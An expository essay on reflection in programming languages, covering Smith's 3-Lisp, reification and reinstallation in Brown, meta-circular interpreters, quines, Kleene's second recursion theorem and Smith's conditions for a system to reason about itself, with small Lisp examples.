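# Reflection and self-reference in programs that inspect and modify their own interpreter

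## What does it mean for a program to inspect and change its own interpreter?

Reflection is the ability of a running system to reason about its own operation and thereby affect it. The idea took its modern form when Brian Cantwell Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, described 3-Lisp, a dialect of Lisp. A 3-Lisp program can access the state of the interpreter running it, change that state and continue. Wand and Friedman (1988), in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, name two kinds of program that need this self-knowledge: artificial intelligence programs that must explain their behaviour to a user, and programs that add new constructs to the language they are written in. The same question has since come up for AI agents that rewrite their own code.

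### Evaluating one small expression

An interpreter, or evaluator (Smith calls it a "processor"), is a program that carries out another program's instructions. Lisp is a good language for watching one at work because its notation is uniform. A compound expression is written in parentheses, with the operation first and the things it operates on after it, so `(+ x 3)` means x plus 3.

The value of `(+ x 3)` depends on `x`, so the interpreter keeps an environment, a record of the value each name stands for at that point in the computation. It also has to keep track of what to do with the answer. Suppose that `(+ x 3)` occurs inside `(* 2 (+ x 3))`, and that the user wants the result on the screen. When the interpreter starts on the sum, it still has to double the sum and print the result. A continuation is a representation of everything that remains to be done once the current expression has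 its value.

With x standing for 4, and an interpreter that works from left to right, the evaluation of the sum goes like this:

| Current expression | Environment | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| `(+ x 3)` | x is 4, `+` is addition | double the value, print it |
| `+` | the same | evaluate `x` and `3`, apply this operation to them, double, print |
| `x` | the same | evaluate `3`, add it to this value, double, print |
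| `3` | the same | add 4 to this value, double, print |

The interpreter then adds 4 and 3 and passes 7 to the continuation it started with, and 14 appears on the screen. The environment stays the same because nothing in the expression gives a name a new value. The continuation grows as the interpreter descends into the parts of the expression and shrinks as their values come in.

Wand and Friedman model the interpreter as a machine with three registers, one for each column of the table. They leave out the store (the contents of memory and the state of input and output), which a fuller account would include. An ordinary program cannot directly access these registers. The expression `(+ x 3)` uses the value of x, but it cannot access the environment as a whole or detect that its result is about to be doubled.

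### Programs as data

Lisp is also convenient because its programs have the same form as its data. In his 1960 paper *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine, Part I*, John McCarthy built the language on what he called S-expressions. An S-expression is either an atomic symbol, such as `X` or `APPLE`, or an ordered pair of S-expressions. A list is a chain of such pairs ending in the symbol `NIL`. Programs handle lists mainly with three operations: `car` takes the first element, `cdr` takes the rest, and `cons` puts a new element on the front. The expression `(+ x 3)` is a list of three elements, so a program can take it apart or build another like it with the same operations it would use on a list of names.

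This creates an ambiguity, because when `x` is 4, the expression `(+ x 3)` in a program could mean either the number 7 or the three-element list. The programmer resolves it with a quote mark, which tells the interpreter to leave the expression that follows unevaluated, so `x` evaluates to 4 while `'x` evaluates to the symbol `x`. The `eval` operation does the opposite and evaluates data as program text. The University of Washington's *Eval and Apply; Meta-circular Interpreters* points out that the two can cancel, since evaluating `'x` with `eval` gives 4 again.

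McCarthy's `eval` began as a definition and later became a tool for programmers. It takes an expression and an environment, which is a list that pairs names with values. The companion function `apply` takes the text of a procedure and some arguments, quotes the arguments so that they stand for themselves, and calls `eval` to do the rest. For example, given the text of a procedure that joins the first element of one list to the front of another, along with the lists `(A B)` and `(C D)`, `apply` returns `(A C D)`. According to McCarthy, `apply` serves in theory as a universal Turing machine, the abstract machine that can imitate all the others, and in practice as an interpreter. He could thus write the rules for running every program in a list-handling language in a single page of that language's own notation. He acknowledged in 1995 that the printed version was not quite right, but the corrections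 did not change the design.

### An interpreter written in its own language

A meta-circular interpreter is an interpreter for a language, written in that same language. A small one for a modern Lisp might read:

```
(define (evaluate e env)
  (cond ((number? e) e)
        ((symbol? e) (look-up e env))
        ((eq? (first e) 'quote) (second e))
        ((eq? (first e) 'if)
         (if (evaluate (second e) env)
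             (evaluate (third e) env)
             (evaluate (fourth e) env)))
        ((eq? (first e) 'lambda)
         (make-procedure (second e) (third e) env))
        (else
         (apply-procedure (evaluate (first e) env)
                          (evaluate-each (rest e) env)))))
```

The word `cond` introduces a series of tests, and the interpreter acts on the first that succeeds. A number is its own value. If the expression is a symbol, the interpreter looks it up in the environment. If it is a quoted expression (`'x` is short for `(quote x)`), the interpreter returns the second element without evaluating it. For an `if`, it evaluates the condition and then only one of the two branches. A `lambda` expression describes a new procedure, so the interpreter stores the parameter names, the body and the current environment for later use. Anything else is a call, so the interpreter evaluates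 the operation and each operand, then passes the results to `apply-procedure`. If the operation is built in, like addition, `apply-procedure` runs it directly. If it came from a `lambda`, `apply-procedure` calls `evaluate` on the body, in the stored environment with the parameters added. The fuller evaluator in *SICP Study* has further lines for assignment, definition and sequences of instructions, which follow the same pattern.

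A Lisp interpreter written in Lisp can seem circular. The textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs* argues that it is reasonable because evaluation is a process and Lisp is a tool for describing processes. This argument holds for readers who already know some Lisp. For anyone else, the interpreter is a weaker definition of the language than it looks, since its line for `if` explains `if` by using `if`. The interpreter also needs another interpreter, or a compiler, to run.

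The code includes the environment, as `env`, but not the continuation, because whatever runs `evaluate` keeps track of the unfinished work. To make the continuation explicit, a programmer adds a third input, `k`, a procedure that takes the value of the current expression and finishes the whole computation. The line for symbols then becomes `((symbol? e) (k (look-up e env)))`, which finds the symbol's value and passes it to the rest of the program. The interpreter's text now mentions all three registers, but the interpreter is still not reflective, because editing that text has no effect on the interpreter that is running the program.

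### Four abilities that share a name

Programmers use "reflection" for at least four different things, and a language can offer some of them without the others.

| Ability | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Running newly built code | `(eval (list '+ 'x 3) env)` | builds the list `(+ x 3)`, then evaluates it |
| Reading one's own structure | `this.getClass().getDeclaredMethods()` (in Java) | lists the methods of the current object's class |
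| Reading one's own running state | `(boundp 'y)` | tells whether y has a value at this moment |
| Changing the rules by which one is run | `(set! quote (make-reifier (lambda (exp env k) (k (first exp)))))` | adds quotation to a language that lacked it |

Running new code is the most widespread of the four. Kirby, Morrison and Stemple illustrate it in *Linguistic Reflection in Java* with the natural join, a database operation that merges two tables on the columns they share. The right code depends on the columns, and under a strict type system no single procedure can handle every case. So their program reads the types of the two tables, writes the source code of a join for exactly those types, calls the compiler and links the result into itself while it runs. It does not change the rules of Java itself. Kirby (1992), in *Reflection and Hyper-Programming in Persistent Programming Systems*,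 had already distinguished this "linguistic" reflection from the "behavioural" kind, which alters how a language executes programs.

Introspection is a program's reading of its own structure or state, so it covers the two middle rows of the table. According to *Objects, Reflection, and Open Languages*, introspection lets a program inspect the objects that implement it but not alter them. Intercession is a program's changing of how it is executed. *What is Reflection?*, part of a handbook for a present-day programming environment, defines it to include altering both the program's own execution state and the meaning of its instructions. The last row of the table is an example of the second kind of change.

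### Reify and reinstall

That last row still needs explaining. To reify is to turn part of the interpreter's hidden state into a value the program can handle. To reinstall is to put such a value, possibly altered, back into the interpreter as its actual state. Wand and Friedman's small language Brown has one built-in operation for each, `make-reifier` and `meaning`, and they introduce the pair with a new construct, `add-immediate`, which evaluates its first part and adds a fixed number to it. With the names changed a little, the definition is:

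```
(set! add-immediate
  (make-reifier
    (lambda (exp env k)
      (meaning (first exp) env
               (lambda (v) (k (+ v (second exp))))))))
```

When the interpreter reaches `(add-immediate x 3)`, with x standing for 4 as before, reification fills the three parameters, giving `exp` the list `(x 3)`, `env` the current environment, and `k` the current continuation. The body then calls `meaning`, which refills the registers with the expression `x`, the old environment, and a new continuation that adds 3 to the value it receives and passes the sum to `k`. The new continuation receives 4, so `k` receives 7. The definition of `quote` is simpler because it never calls `meaning`. It passes the first part of the expression, unevaluated, straight to `k`.

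Reifying takes some conversion, because the interpreter's data may not be in a form that the program can use. *3-lisp*, a commentary on Smith's language, illustrates this with a machine-code interpreter that is itself written in machine code. The program it runs has a register R0, whose contents the interpreter typically stores somewhere other than its own R0. An address in the program likewise corresponds to a different address in the interpreter. Something must translate these registers and addresses before the program can access its interpreter's state.

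A reflective procedure can change the values it receives from the interpreter before handing them back. In *Computational reflection*, Maes gives a procedure that looks up a name in the reified environment and, if the name has no value, binds it to 1 before the computation continues. If x is 36 and y is 12, dividing x by the procedure's result for y gives 3. If y has no value, the division gives 36, whereas an ordinary Lisp would have stopped with an error.

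### Which "reflection"?

"Reflection" has been used in several senses. *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (des Rivières, 1984) begins with the dictionary sense, the mind's knowledge of itself and its operations, and extends it to programs that deal with their own execution. Smith used the word in this sense in 1982. By 1986, Maes reports, Smith had renamed that ability "introspection" and kept "reflection" for systems that also represent themselves in relation to the world around them, though nobody had yet built such a system. Wand and Friedman apply "reflection" only to the reinstalling step. According to *3-lisp*, people now more usually call Smith's version "reification". The everyday sense is looser than any of these. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Reflection in Programming* (2026) defines reflection as a program's ability to deal with its own code, whether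 by examining it, modifying it or running the modified version.

Logicians use the word "reflection" in a separate sense. Roughly, a reflection principle lets one infer P from "this theory proves P". Maes mentions a related idea in logic-based programming languages, where the term refers to the mechanisms that carry results between a theory and a second theory about it.

Here "reflection" means what Smith meant by it in 1982, the ability of a running system to reason about its own operation and thereby affect it. The logicians' notion is always called a "reflection principle", and Wand and Friedman's step is always called "reinstalling".

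### A debugger

Programmers want this ability for quite ordinary reasons, and debugging is the plainest. To follow a computation, Maes observes, a programmer often adds extra statements to the program and later has to take them out again, which tends to introduce new errors. The usual alternative is a debugger that relies on special hooks in the language's implementation. In a language like Brown the heart of a debugger is a few lines of ordinary code:

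```
(set! pause
  (make-reifier
    (lambda (exp env k)
      (meaning (first exp) (show-and-edit exp env) k))))
```

Suppose a programmer has written `(pause (/ total count))` where a program computes an average. Before the division runs, the interpreter reifies its state. The procedure `show-and-edit`, which the programmer would have to supply, displays the expression and the environment and waits. The programmer sees that `count` is 0, changes it to 4, and lets the program continue. Then `meaning` reinstalls the division with the corrected environment and the original continuation, and the rest of the program receives the average as if it had never paused.

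The same pattern works without a person intervening. Maes describes a search procedure in Zeta-Lisp, a commercial Lisp dialect of the 1980s, that climbs from each node of a graph to the node above it. If the graph accidentally contains a loop, the search keeps climbing until the interpreter runs out of stack, the memory that holds unfinished work. A handler catches that event and checks the graph for a loop. The check has to be iterative, since a recursive one would also exhaust the stack. If the handler finds a loop, it stops the search with an error message. If the graph is just very large, the search resumes where it left off, with a larger stack.

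## How can a program contain a description of itself?

A program that reasons about itself needs a description of itself, and it is not obvious that a complete one can fit inside the program. The simplest program that outputs a text Q is "print Q". That program is longer than Q, as *Programs as Diagrams* (2022) points out, so it cannot be Q. Lisp has the same difficulty, since getting `'hello` as a value takes `''hello`, and getting `''hello` takes `'''hello`. A program that held its whole text in a quotation would have to include that quotation inside itself.

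Some programs output their own text. Programmers call them quines, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, and consider it cheating for a quine to open its source file and print the contents. A quine instead quotes only part of its text and computes the rest.

### A quine in two halves

Moss (2023), in *Algebra of Self-Expression*, gives an example in Lisp. With its variable renamed `d`, for data, it reads:

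```
((lambda (d) (list d (list 'quote d)))
 '(lambda (d) (list d (list 'quote d))))
```

Apart from the quote mark and the outer parentheses, the two lines are the same. If H stands for the text they share, the program is `(H 'H)`, which calls H on its own quoted text. The interpreter evaluates the first H and gets a procedure with one parameter, `d`. It leaves the second H unevaluated, so `d` stands for the text of H. The procedure then builds a two-element list. The first element is `d`, which is H, and the second is the result of `(list 'quote d)`, which is `(quote H)`, the long form of `'H`. The resulting list is `(H 'H)`, the program itself.

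Written on one line, the program has 78 characters and H has 37, so the quotation covers less than half of the program. The quotation does not have to include itself, because the program can produce it by putting a quote mark in front of H. H serves as instructions in the first line and as data in the second. The program uses the data twice, once unchanged and once with the quote mark added. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) compares John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine to a quine. That machine also uses its description both as instructions and as data. One part follows the description on a tape to build a new machine, and another part copies the tape without following it.

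None of this depends on Lisp. Moss also builds a quine out of English instructions for a person with a sheet of paper. One instruction, which he calls `diag`, tells the person to add, in front of whatever is on the sheet, an instruction to write it. If the sheet has `sit` on it, it becomes `write "sit", sit`. If the sheet has `diag` on it, it becomes `write "diag", diag`, which is a quine. Someone who follows it with a blank sheet first writes `diag` and then carries out `diag`, which adds `write "diag"` in front and so reproduces the original instructions.

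Moss argues that all quines are much the same apart from inessential details. His proof covers quines in two small formal languages built around an operation like diag. The Python quines he found online work by substituting one string into another, and he leaves open how to account for them fully.

### Kleene's second recursion theorem

A quine only prints its own text, but a program can use its own text for any computable purpose. This follows from Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem of 1938. In the theorem's best-known form, f is any computable procedure that takes the text of a program and always returns the text of a program. For every such f, there is a program e that computes the same function as the program f(e).

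The proof needs one tool, the s-m-n function. Suppose p is a program with two inputs. The s-m-n function, s, takes the text of p and a value x for the first input, and returns the text of a program that needs only the second. If p multiplies two numbers, s(p, 3) is a program that triples one. The name comes from the general case, in which s fixes m inputs and leaves n open. Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, shows how little work this takes: s deletes the first input from the program's list of inputs and adds a line at the top that sets that variable to the quoted value. It edits the text of p and never runs p. Writing run(p, z) for the result of running p on z, the rule is:

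```
run(s(p, x), z) = run(p, x, z)
```

Now take any transformation f, and write a program m with two inputs, x and z. The program m computes s(x, x), applies f to the result, and runs the program it gets on z. That last step requires an interpreter for the language, such as Lisp's `eval`. Let e be s(m, m), the program m with its own text fixed as its first input. Then:

```
run(e, z) = run(s(m, m), z)       because e is s(m, m)
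          = run(m, m, z)          by the rule for s
          = run(f(s(m, m)), z)    because that is what m does
          = run(f(e), z)          because e is s(m, m)
```

So on every input, e and f(e) either give the same result or both run forever. This construction is the same as the quine's, with m in place of H and s supplying the quoted copy.

Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, credits this version to Hartley Rogers. Kleene's own version is more direct. For any program p with two inputs, there is a program e with one input such that run(e, z) = run(p, e, z). This follows from Rogers's version by taking f(x) to be s(p, x). A programmer can therefore write p as though its first input were the text of the finished program, and the theorem guarantees that such a finished program exists. Kleene's direct proof uses s but no interpreter. Jones carries it out in a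 tiny language with assignment and list operations but no tests or loops.

Jones also says the finished program contains one copy of the programmer's code, one copy of the code for s, and a quotation that contains both again. When printed, it is considerably longer than what the programmer wrote, but the copies can share storage in memory.

### A program that measures itself

The quine needs only a small change to become a program that computes its own length. Suppose `size` is a procedure that counts the symbols and numbers in an expression:

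```
((lambda (d) (size (list d (list 'quote d))))
 '(lambda (d) (size (list d (list 'quote d)))))
```

The inner `list` expression builds the text of the whole program, as before, and `size` counts its symbols. Each half has nine symbols (`'quote` counts as two, since it is short for `(quote quote)`), and the quote mark between the halves stands for one more, so the value is 19. Any other procedure could replace `size`. With one that compares the text to an input, the program would return true for its own text and false for any other input.

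In this example, the transformation f turns a program into one that returns the original's size. Applied to the program above, f gives the one-symbol program `19`, which has the same value but a very different text. The theorem guarantees only that e and f(e) behave alike. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) illustrates this with a numbered list of all programs and the transformation that adds 1 to a program's number. No number equals itself plus 1, but somewhere in the list two neighbouring programs compute the same function.

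Fenner uses a program's ability to compute its own length to show that nobody can write a perfect program shrinker, one that turns every program into the shortest program with the same behaviour. If such a shrinker existed, one could write a program R that computes its own length and feeds the shrinker one program after another until it returns a program longer than R. The search must end, because there are infinitely many different behaviours and only finitely many programs no longer than R. R then runs the returned program on R's input. R therefore behaves exactly like that program but is shorter, so the shrinker did not return the shortest one. A similar argument rules out a shrinker whose output length is always at most the square of the shortest possible length, and Fenner proves a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem using the same technique.

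### What a program computes and how it is written

Replacing a piece of code in the length program with an equivalent one can change the result, which programmers normally expect to stay the same. For example, writing `(+ 0 (size ...))` in both halves of the program above only adds zero to a number, but it raises the value from 19 to 23 because the text is now longer.

A program's extension is the function it computes, meaning the result it gives for each input. Its intension is how it is written. The terms come from philosophy, where the usual example is that "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus but describe it differently. Similarly, `(+ x 3)` and `(+ 3 x)` have the same extension but different intensions.

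In *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion*, Kavvos (2017) uses this distinction to separate two kinds of recursion. Most programming languages offer extensional recursion, in which a program calls itself and uses only the value returned. For example, a program can compute the factorial of n by calling itself to get the factorial of n − 1 and multiplying the result by n. Replacing that call with a call to any other factorial program would give the same result. In intensional recursion, a program has a full copy of its own source code and can do anything computable with it. If it also has an interpreter, it can call itself by running that code, so intensional recursion includes the extensional kind.

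Kavvos makes the difference exact by calling a transformation f extensional if, whenever a and b compute the same function, f(a) and f(b) do too. The transformation that produces the length program is not extensional, since two equivalent programs can have different sizes. Neither is one that Kavvos calls daft, which numbers all programs, then adds 1 to the even numbers and subtracts 1 from the odd ones. The recursion theorem applies to both. For the second, it gives a program whose behaviour depends on whether its number is odd or even, which Kavvos sees no use for beyond certain proofs and some kinds of reflection. Computer viruses are a more practical case, because they have to propagate their own code. In 1990, Leonard Adleman used the theorem to construct a program that counts as a virus under his mathematical definition.

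A procedure cannot recover a program's text from its value. Kavvos repeats a short argument for this from the lambda calculus, the theory of functions behind Lisp's `lambda`. Let I be the function that returns its argument. I applied to itself returns I, so "I applied to I" and "I" are equal, and every function must give the same result for both. But their texts differ, so a function that returned the text of its argument would have to give two different results. No such function can exist in the calculus. Similarly, a Lisp procedure that receives 7 cannot determine whether the programmer wrote `7` or `(+ 4 3)`, which is why an interpreter has to handle `quote` as a separate case.

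A program that already has some quoted text is much less restricted. Kavvos notes that ordinary functions can run a quoted program, combine two quoted programs into one, and quote a quotation again. The quine's `(list d (list 'quote d))` does the last two. A program can therefore access its own code only if some of that code is already present as text, and everything it then does with the code operates on the code's intension.

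### Text without state

*Intensionality, Intensional Recursion, and the Gödel-Löb axiom* (2017) claims that the recursion theorem allows the kind of reflection Smith envisaged. This seems right for programs that reason about their own code, but Smith's programs can also access the state of the interpreter running them, and the theorem does not provide that access.

The program's text stays the same throughout a run, while the environment and the continuation change from step to step. If a programmer puts the length program inside `(* 2 ...)`, it still returns 19, and its text does not show that the interpreter will then double the result. The programmer could rebuild the program so that its text includes the doubling. But in a loop that runs a thousand times, the text would be the same on every round, so it would not show which one was running.

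A program with its own text and an interpreter can simulate itself, which is somewhat closer to reflection. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, though they add that this does not establish that any current language model can do so. The program can examine the state of the simulated copy this way, but it cannot access the environment and continuation of the interpreter running the original.

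A machine built by the theorem spends the first part of its run computing its own description, and Fenner stresses that it does not start with one. A language can instead supply the program's text directly, and Jones recounts an experiment that led one language's designers to do this. When they used Kleene's construction to compute the factorial of n, the interpreter ended up interpreting itself n levels deep, which took exponential time. So they added a constant whose value is the text of the running program, which the interpreter must have anyway, and an instruction that runs program text on the interpreter already running. The time became linear, although every program in the language now had the overhead of interpretation.

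Changing the description has no effect on the running program. In the length program, `(list d (list 'quote d))` produces an ordinary list. The program could delete half of that list or replace `size` with `+`, and the interpreter would keep running the original instructions. Passing the altered list to `eval` would start another computation and leave the first one unchanged.

A change to the program also doesn't automatically update the description. If the programmer adds the harmless `(+ 0 ...)` to the first half only, the program has 21 symbols and numbers but still returns 19, because it builds its description from the second half, which is now out of date. The program and its description agreed before only because the programmer had written the same thing twice, and the theorem does not provide what Smith called a causal connection between them.

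## What does a system need in order to reason about itself?

In *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (1984), Smith sets three requirements for a system to reason about itself. They go beyond self-reference, since a program can contain its whole text without meeting them. The system needs an embedded theory, which is an account of how it works, held in its own structures and stated in its own language. It needs a causal connection between itself and the account, so that a change in either one changes the other. It also needs a vantage point that is detached enough for it to have itself in view and close enough for it to see the details.

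A program that computes its own length has a description of itself, which lets it count the symbols in its text, but it has no theory of what `lambda` does or the order in which the interpreter works. A system with such a theory is not much better at reasoning about itself if the theory has no causal connection to its behaviour. Smith compares that system to a drunk who talks about the evils of drink without realising that the story applies to him.

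### The canoeist and the debugger

Smith asks the reader to imagine capsizing in difficult rapids and swimming ashore to work out what went wrong. The canoeist needs a description of what she was doing when the canoe went over, not just her name or a general description of herself. Her conclusions must also affect what she does next. In a similar story in Smith's thesis, the canoeist realizes that it would be better to lean downstream when leaving an eddy. Her reflection is worthless if she merely enjoys imagining her improved self and then capsizes the same way again.

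The causal connection runs both ways between events and their descriptions. Smith compares this to a magic kingdom where any cake automatically produces its recipe and any recipe produces its cake. Self-reference in mathematics involves no causation, because mathematical systems do not run.

An ordinary debugger roughly meets these requirements. It reads stack frames, the records in which a language's implementation keeps the variables and unfinished work of each procedure call. Smith regards these as descriptions of the computation, written in a rather inelegant language. They are always available and always true, because the implementation uses them to run the program. The debugger also has commands that write altered values back into the frames, so changing the description changes the computation. The vantage point takes the most care, because the debugger typically has to work around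 its own stack frames to keep its variables from clashing with those of the program it examines.

The connection sometimes has to take effect after a delay. A person may decide that whenever she starts behaving badly in some particular way, she will stop, calm down and think about how such episodes went before. Smith points out that she then has to leave herself in a state that will trigger the reflection later, without constantly watching herself in the meantime. A program can do the same with the handler that checks a graph for loops when the stack overflows.

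### Six properties of reflection

Smith's thesis of 1982 lists six properties that Smith expected any reflective system to have. It does not sort them under the three requirements of the later paper, but they fit fairly well:

| Property | Meaning | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Causally connected self-reference | The system's description of itself affects what the system does, and the reverse | Causal connection |
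| Theory-relative self-knowledge | The system describes itself in the terms of one theory among several possible ones | Embedded theory |
| A step back | The system has access to its state of a moment earlier, never to its present state | Vantage point |
| Finer control | A program can examine and change steps that the interpreter normally takes automatically | Causal connection, from description to event |
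| Partial detachment | Some background always remains out of view | Vantage point |
| A place in the kernel | The core of the language has to provide reflection, because a program cannot add it | Causal connection |

Finer control is more a benefit than a condition. It lets a designer keep the core of a language small and strict while users adjust its behaviour for unusual cases. Smith grants that programs using it run less efficiently. Theory-relativity, the step back and the place in the kernel are less obvious, and each needs an argument.

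### What the theory leaves out

A system needs a set of concepts in which to describe itself. For Lisp these are usually environments and continuations, which people introduced to explain the language. Smith notes that nobody can write a test in an ordinary Lisp that is true only of environments, because the language has no such objects. In a reflective Lisp, programs can handle environments and continuations as objects.

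A reflective language based on a different explanation of how programs run would have different things to reify. The lambda calculus, for instance, has no environments. It replaces a name with its value throughout the text, so if x stands for 4, `(+ x 3)` becomes `(+ 4 3)`. A reflective language built on the lambda calculus could run the same programs, but it would have no environment to reify. Maes's procedure for giving a missing name the value 1 would have to work some other way, perhaps by searching the remaining text for names that had not been replaced.

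The theory also determines what stays hidden from the program. Smith says a theory absorbs a feature if it explains the feature by using it. Logicians do this when they explain that "P and Q" is true if P is true and Q is true, and the meta-circular interpreter does it when its line for `if` uses `if`. The short version of that interpreter makes the environment explicit but absorbs the continuation. A reflective language based on it would let programs change the values of variables, but not what happens next.

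3-Lisp makes the environment and the continuation explicit, but leaves implicit the memory that stores programs and data and the activity that carries a computation forward. Smith says he had no theory of what a process is, and so no way to turn one into a value. He leaves such choices to the designer. A language might let each procedure request only the parts it needs, so that a procedure that checks whether a name has a value would not have to deal with continuations.

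A system cannot make everything about itself explicit, and Maes gives two reasons. First, a representation never contains complete information about the thing it represents. Second, a system can modify itself only so far and still run, so it must have some kernel that it cannot modify.

### A moment earlier

The debugging procedure `pause`, used earlier in a program that computes an average, shows why a system can never inspect its present state. By the time `show-and-edit` displays the state just before the division, the interpreter is in a different state. Its environment now includes names such as `exp` and `k`, which the averaging program never used, and its continuation is to pass the edited environment to `meaning`. Neither this environment nor this continuation appears on the screen. The programmer could reify them by putting a second `pause` inside `show-and-edit`, but the code that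 displayed the result would have its own environment and continuation.

Smith chose the word "reflective" over "reflexive" because he could make no sense of a process that thinks about the fact that it is, at that very instant, thinking about itself. A reflecting process can instead have an account, possibly a complete one, of what it was doing just before. The delay does little harm in `pause`, because the division is suspended and its description stays true until the program resumes.

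Reflection never gives a system a completely outside view of itself. Smith compares it to two people interrupting a conversation to settle the meaning of a contentious word, which they have to do with other words. Whenever a system makes one background explicit, it relies on another that is still implicit.

A system therefore needs a vantage point between two extremes that Smith describes. A traditional debugger is so closely connected to the program that it risks interfering with its own operation, while a meta-circular interpreter has no effective access to what is going on.

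### Why a meta-circular interpreter fails

That second judgement may seem surprising, since a meta-circular interpreter looks like just the embedded theory that Smith asks for. The trouble appears when a programmer tries to use it on a computation already in progress:

```
(define x 4)
(evaluate '(+ x 3) start-env)
```

Suppose `x` is 4 in the real interpreter, and `evaluate` is given `(+ x 3)` to run in `start-env`, an environment that contains `+` but not `x`. `evaluate` looks for `x` only in `start-env`, so it doesn't find a value. If the programmer adds `x` to `start-env` with the value 10, the result is 13, and the real `x` is still 4. Control works the same way. If a program that `evaluate` is running executes an instruction to quit, that program ends and `evaluate` keeps running.

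The two interpreters do agree in a weaker sense. Smith observes that running an entire computation through the meta-circular interpreter gives the same results as running it directly on the real one, apart from the time taken. But a program cannot switch between them partway through, because nothing passes the real interpreter's environment and continuation to `evaluate`. Someone who already knew the real interpreter's state could write matching inputs for `evaluate`, as Smith acknowledges in the thesis, but changes to those inputs would not affect the real interpreter.

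So the meta-circular interpreter supplies a theory without a causal connection in either direction. Smith begins his remedy by supposing that the program had been running through the meta-circular interpreter from the start. That interpreter's inputs would then be a true description of the program's state, and an interruption would make them available. The code that examined them might then need to examine itself, which would require another interpreter above the first, and so on in the infinite regress on which 3-Lisp is built.

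### Why a program cannot add reflection

The thesis also gives an example from automated reasoning of what goes wrong without this connection. A program for repairing electronic circuits might use the rule "if you cannot prove that p is false, assume p" to assume that the power supply works unless someone has said otherwise. Suppose the program relies on a theorem prover for ordinary logic, in which a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion. The programmer could write the rule as a logical sentence about which other sentences are provable and give it to the prover. According to Smith, the resulting system would reason about a reasoner that makes assumptions but would make none itself.

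Maes describes a real system that did follow such a rule. EMYCIN, a program for building expert systems, allowed a medical rule that concluded that no factors interfered with a patient's bleeding if it was not known whether any did. The rule is safe only after every ordinary rule that might settle the question has been tried, but EMYCIN in principle ran its rules in arbitrary order. Its interpreter therefore contained what Maes calls an obscure piece of code to delay such rules. The rule worked because EMYCIN's developers had provided for it in the interpreter, as one would expect from Smith's argument.

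A programmer can write an interpreter for a reflective language in a non-reflective one, and programs in the new language will then be reflective. Smith, for example, ran 3-Lisp on a PDP-10, a computer that is not itself reflective, and he insists on distinguishing a language from the machine or language that implements it. Still, no program can obtain state that its own interpreter keeps hidden. This narrower claim is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how much a kernel has to provide before programmers can build the rest.

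### Three behaviours

Smith's thesis answers that question with three behaviours that the language must support:

1. At any point in a computation, a full description of its state is available for inspection and modification.
2. The computation can resume at any point in accordance with that description, including any changes.
3. The procedures that work with these descriptions are open to description and review in the same way, to any depth.

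The `pause` procedure relies on the first two. The third matters when the tool itself goes wrong. If `show-and-edit` displays the wrong value for `count`, the programmer should be able to pause it and look at its state with the same operations. A debugger that works by avoiding its own stack frames makes this difficult.

The 1984 paper also gives a method for making other languages reflective. A designer writes a theory of the language in the style of a meta-circular interpreter, embeds that theory in the language, and connects the two with procedures that a program can call but that run inside its interpreter. Smith thought the method would work for any sequential language, but he left concurrent systems aside. He reported that work had begun on reflective versions of Prolog and of a Lisp without side effects.

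### Lighter definitions

Maes sets fewer conditions. She calls a system and the domain it deals with causally connected if a change in either leads to a corresponding change in the other. In a program that steers a robot arm, for example, a data structure represents the arm's position. If something pushes the arm, the structure changes to match, and if the program changes the structure, the arm moves. She defines a reflective system as one that reasons about itself in this causally connected way.

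Maes's definition applies to systems built from rules or objects as well as to Lisp, and the self-representation need only cover some aspects of the system. The definition is easier to apply because it does not mention a vantage point, but it also overlooks a difference between the arm and the self. A program can read the arm's position without moving the arm, but when it reads its own continuation, its state has already changed because the reading has a continuation too. Her statement that a reflective system always has an accurate representation of itself is therefore best taken to cover only the parts the system is not using at that moment to inspect itself.

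Friedman and Wand went further in their 1984 paper, *Reification: Reflection without Metaphysics*. The "metaphysics" they thought unnecessary is largely Smith's theory of meaning. Smith spends well over half of his thesis rebuilding Lisp to separate what an expression stands for from what the interpreter does with it, and he considers this "semantical cleanliness" by far the most important prerequisite for any treatment of reflection. He complains, for example, that the Lisps of the time evaluated `(+ 1 '2)` to 3, although `'2` stands for a numeral, which is a symbol inside the machine, and a number cannot be added to a symbol.

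The examples in Brown suggest that he overstated the case. Brown's two operations provide both directions of the causal connection, and neither `add-immediate` nor `pause` depends on the difference between numerals and numbers. The 1984 paper makes the more modest claim that a reflective version of an unreformed Lisp would be more complicated and harder to understand. That seems easier to defend, especially for programs that build and take apart a lot of quoted code.

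### Two hypotheses about reasoning

The theory of meaning mattered to Smith because he hoped to learn how a machine could reason about its own reasoning. The argument that 3-Lisp is a step in that direction rests on two hypotheses.

Smith attributes the knowledge representation hypothesis to most AI researchers of his day. It holds that any machine that reasons intelligently contains structures that outside observers naturally read as statements of what it knows, and that these structures produce its behaviour through their form alone. If a program knows that dinosaurs were warm-blooded, some part of it represents that fact and causes it to answer questions about their habitat as it does. The interpreter works only with the form of that part, just as it can turn `(+ 2 3)` into 5 without access to the fact that the symbol 2 stands for a number.

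The reflection hypothesis builds on this by claiming that if a process can reason about the world by manipulating representations of it, then it can reason about itself by manipulating representations of its own structures and operations. Smith gives the example of thinking about Virginia Falls in northern Canada, then noticing that he tends to do so whenever he ought to be writing his next sentence. On the hypothesis, his mind first manipulates representations of the waterfall, then representations of those representations. The symbols are of a different kind, but the computation is much the same. The idea is attractive because it explains reflection by a process that is not itself reflective.

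Smith adopted the representation hypothesis because he thought it deserved attention, but he did not believe it. He saw no reason to accept that knowledge must always take this form, and he doubted even that anyone could build a machine that knew things this way. He also warned that representation alone does not make a program reflective. A program may consist entirely of representations that its interpreter can read, but that is no reason to expect the program to have access to them.

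The reflection hypothesis applies only if reasoning about the world works the way it assumes. Even then, reasoning about oneself requires more than the hypothesis's wording suggests, because a system changes its own state by examining it. Smith therefore had to add requirements that a theory of an external object, such as a waterfall, would not need.

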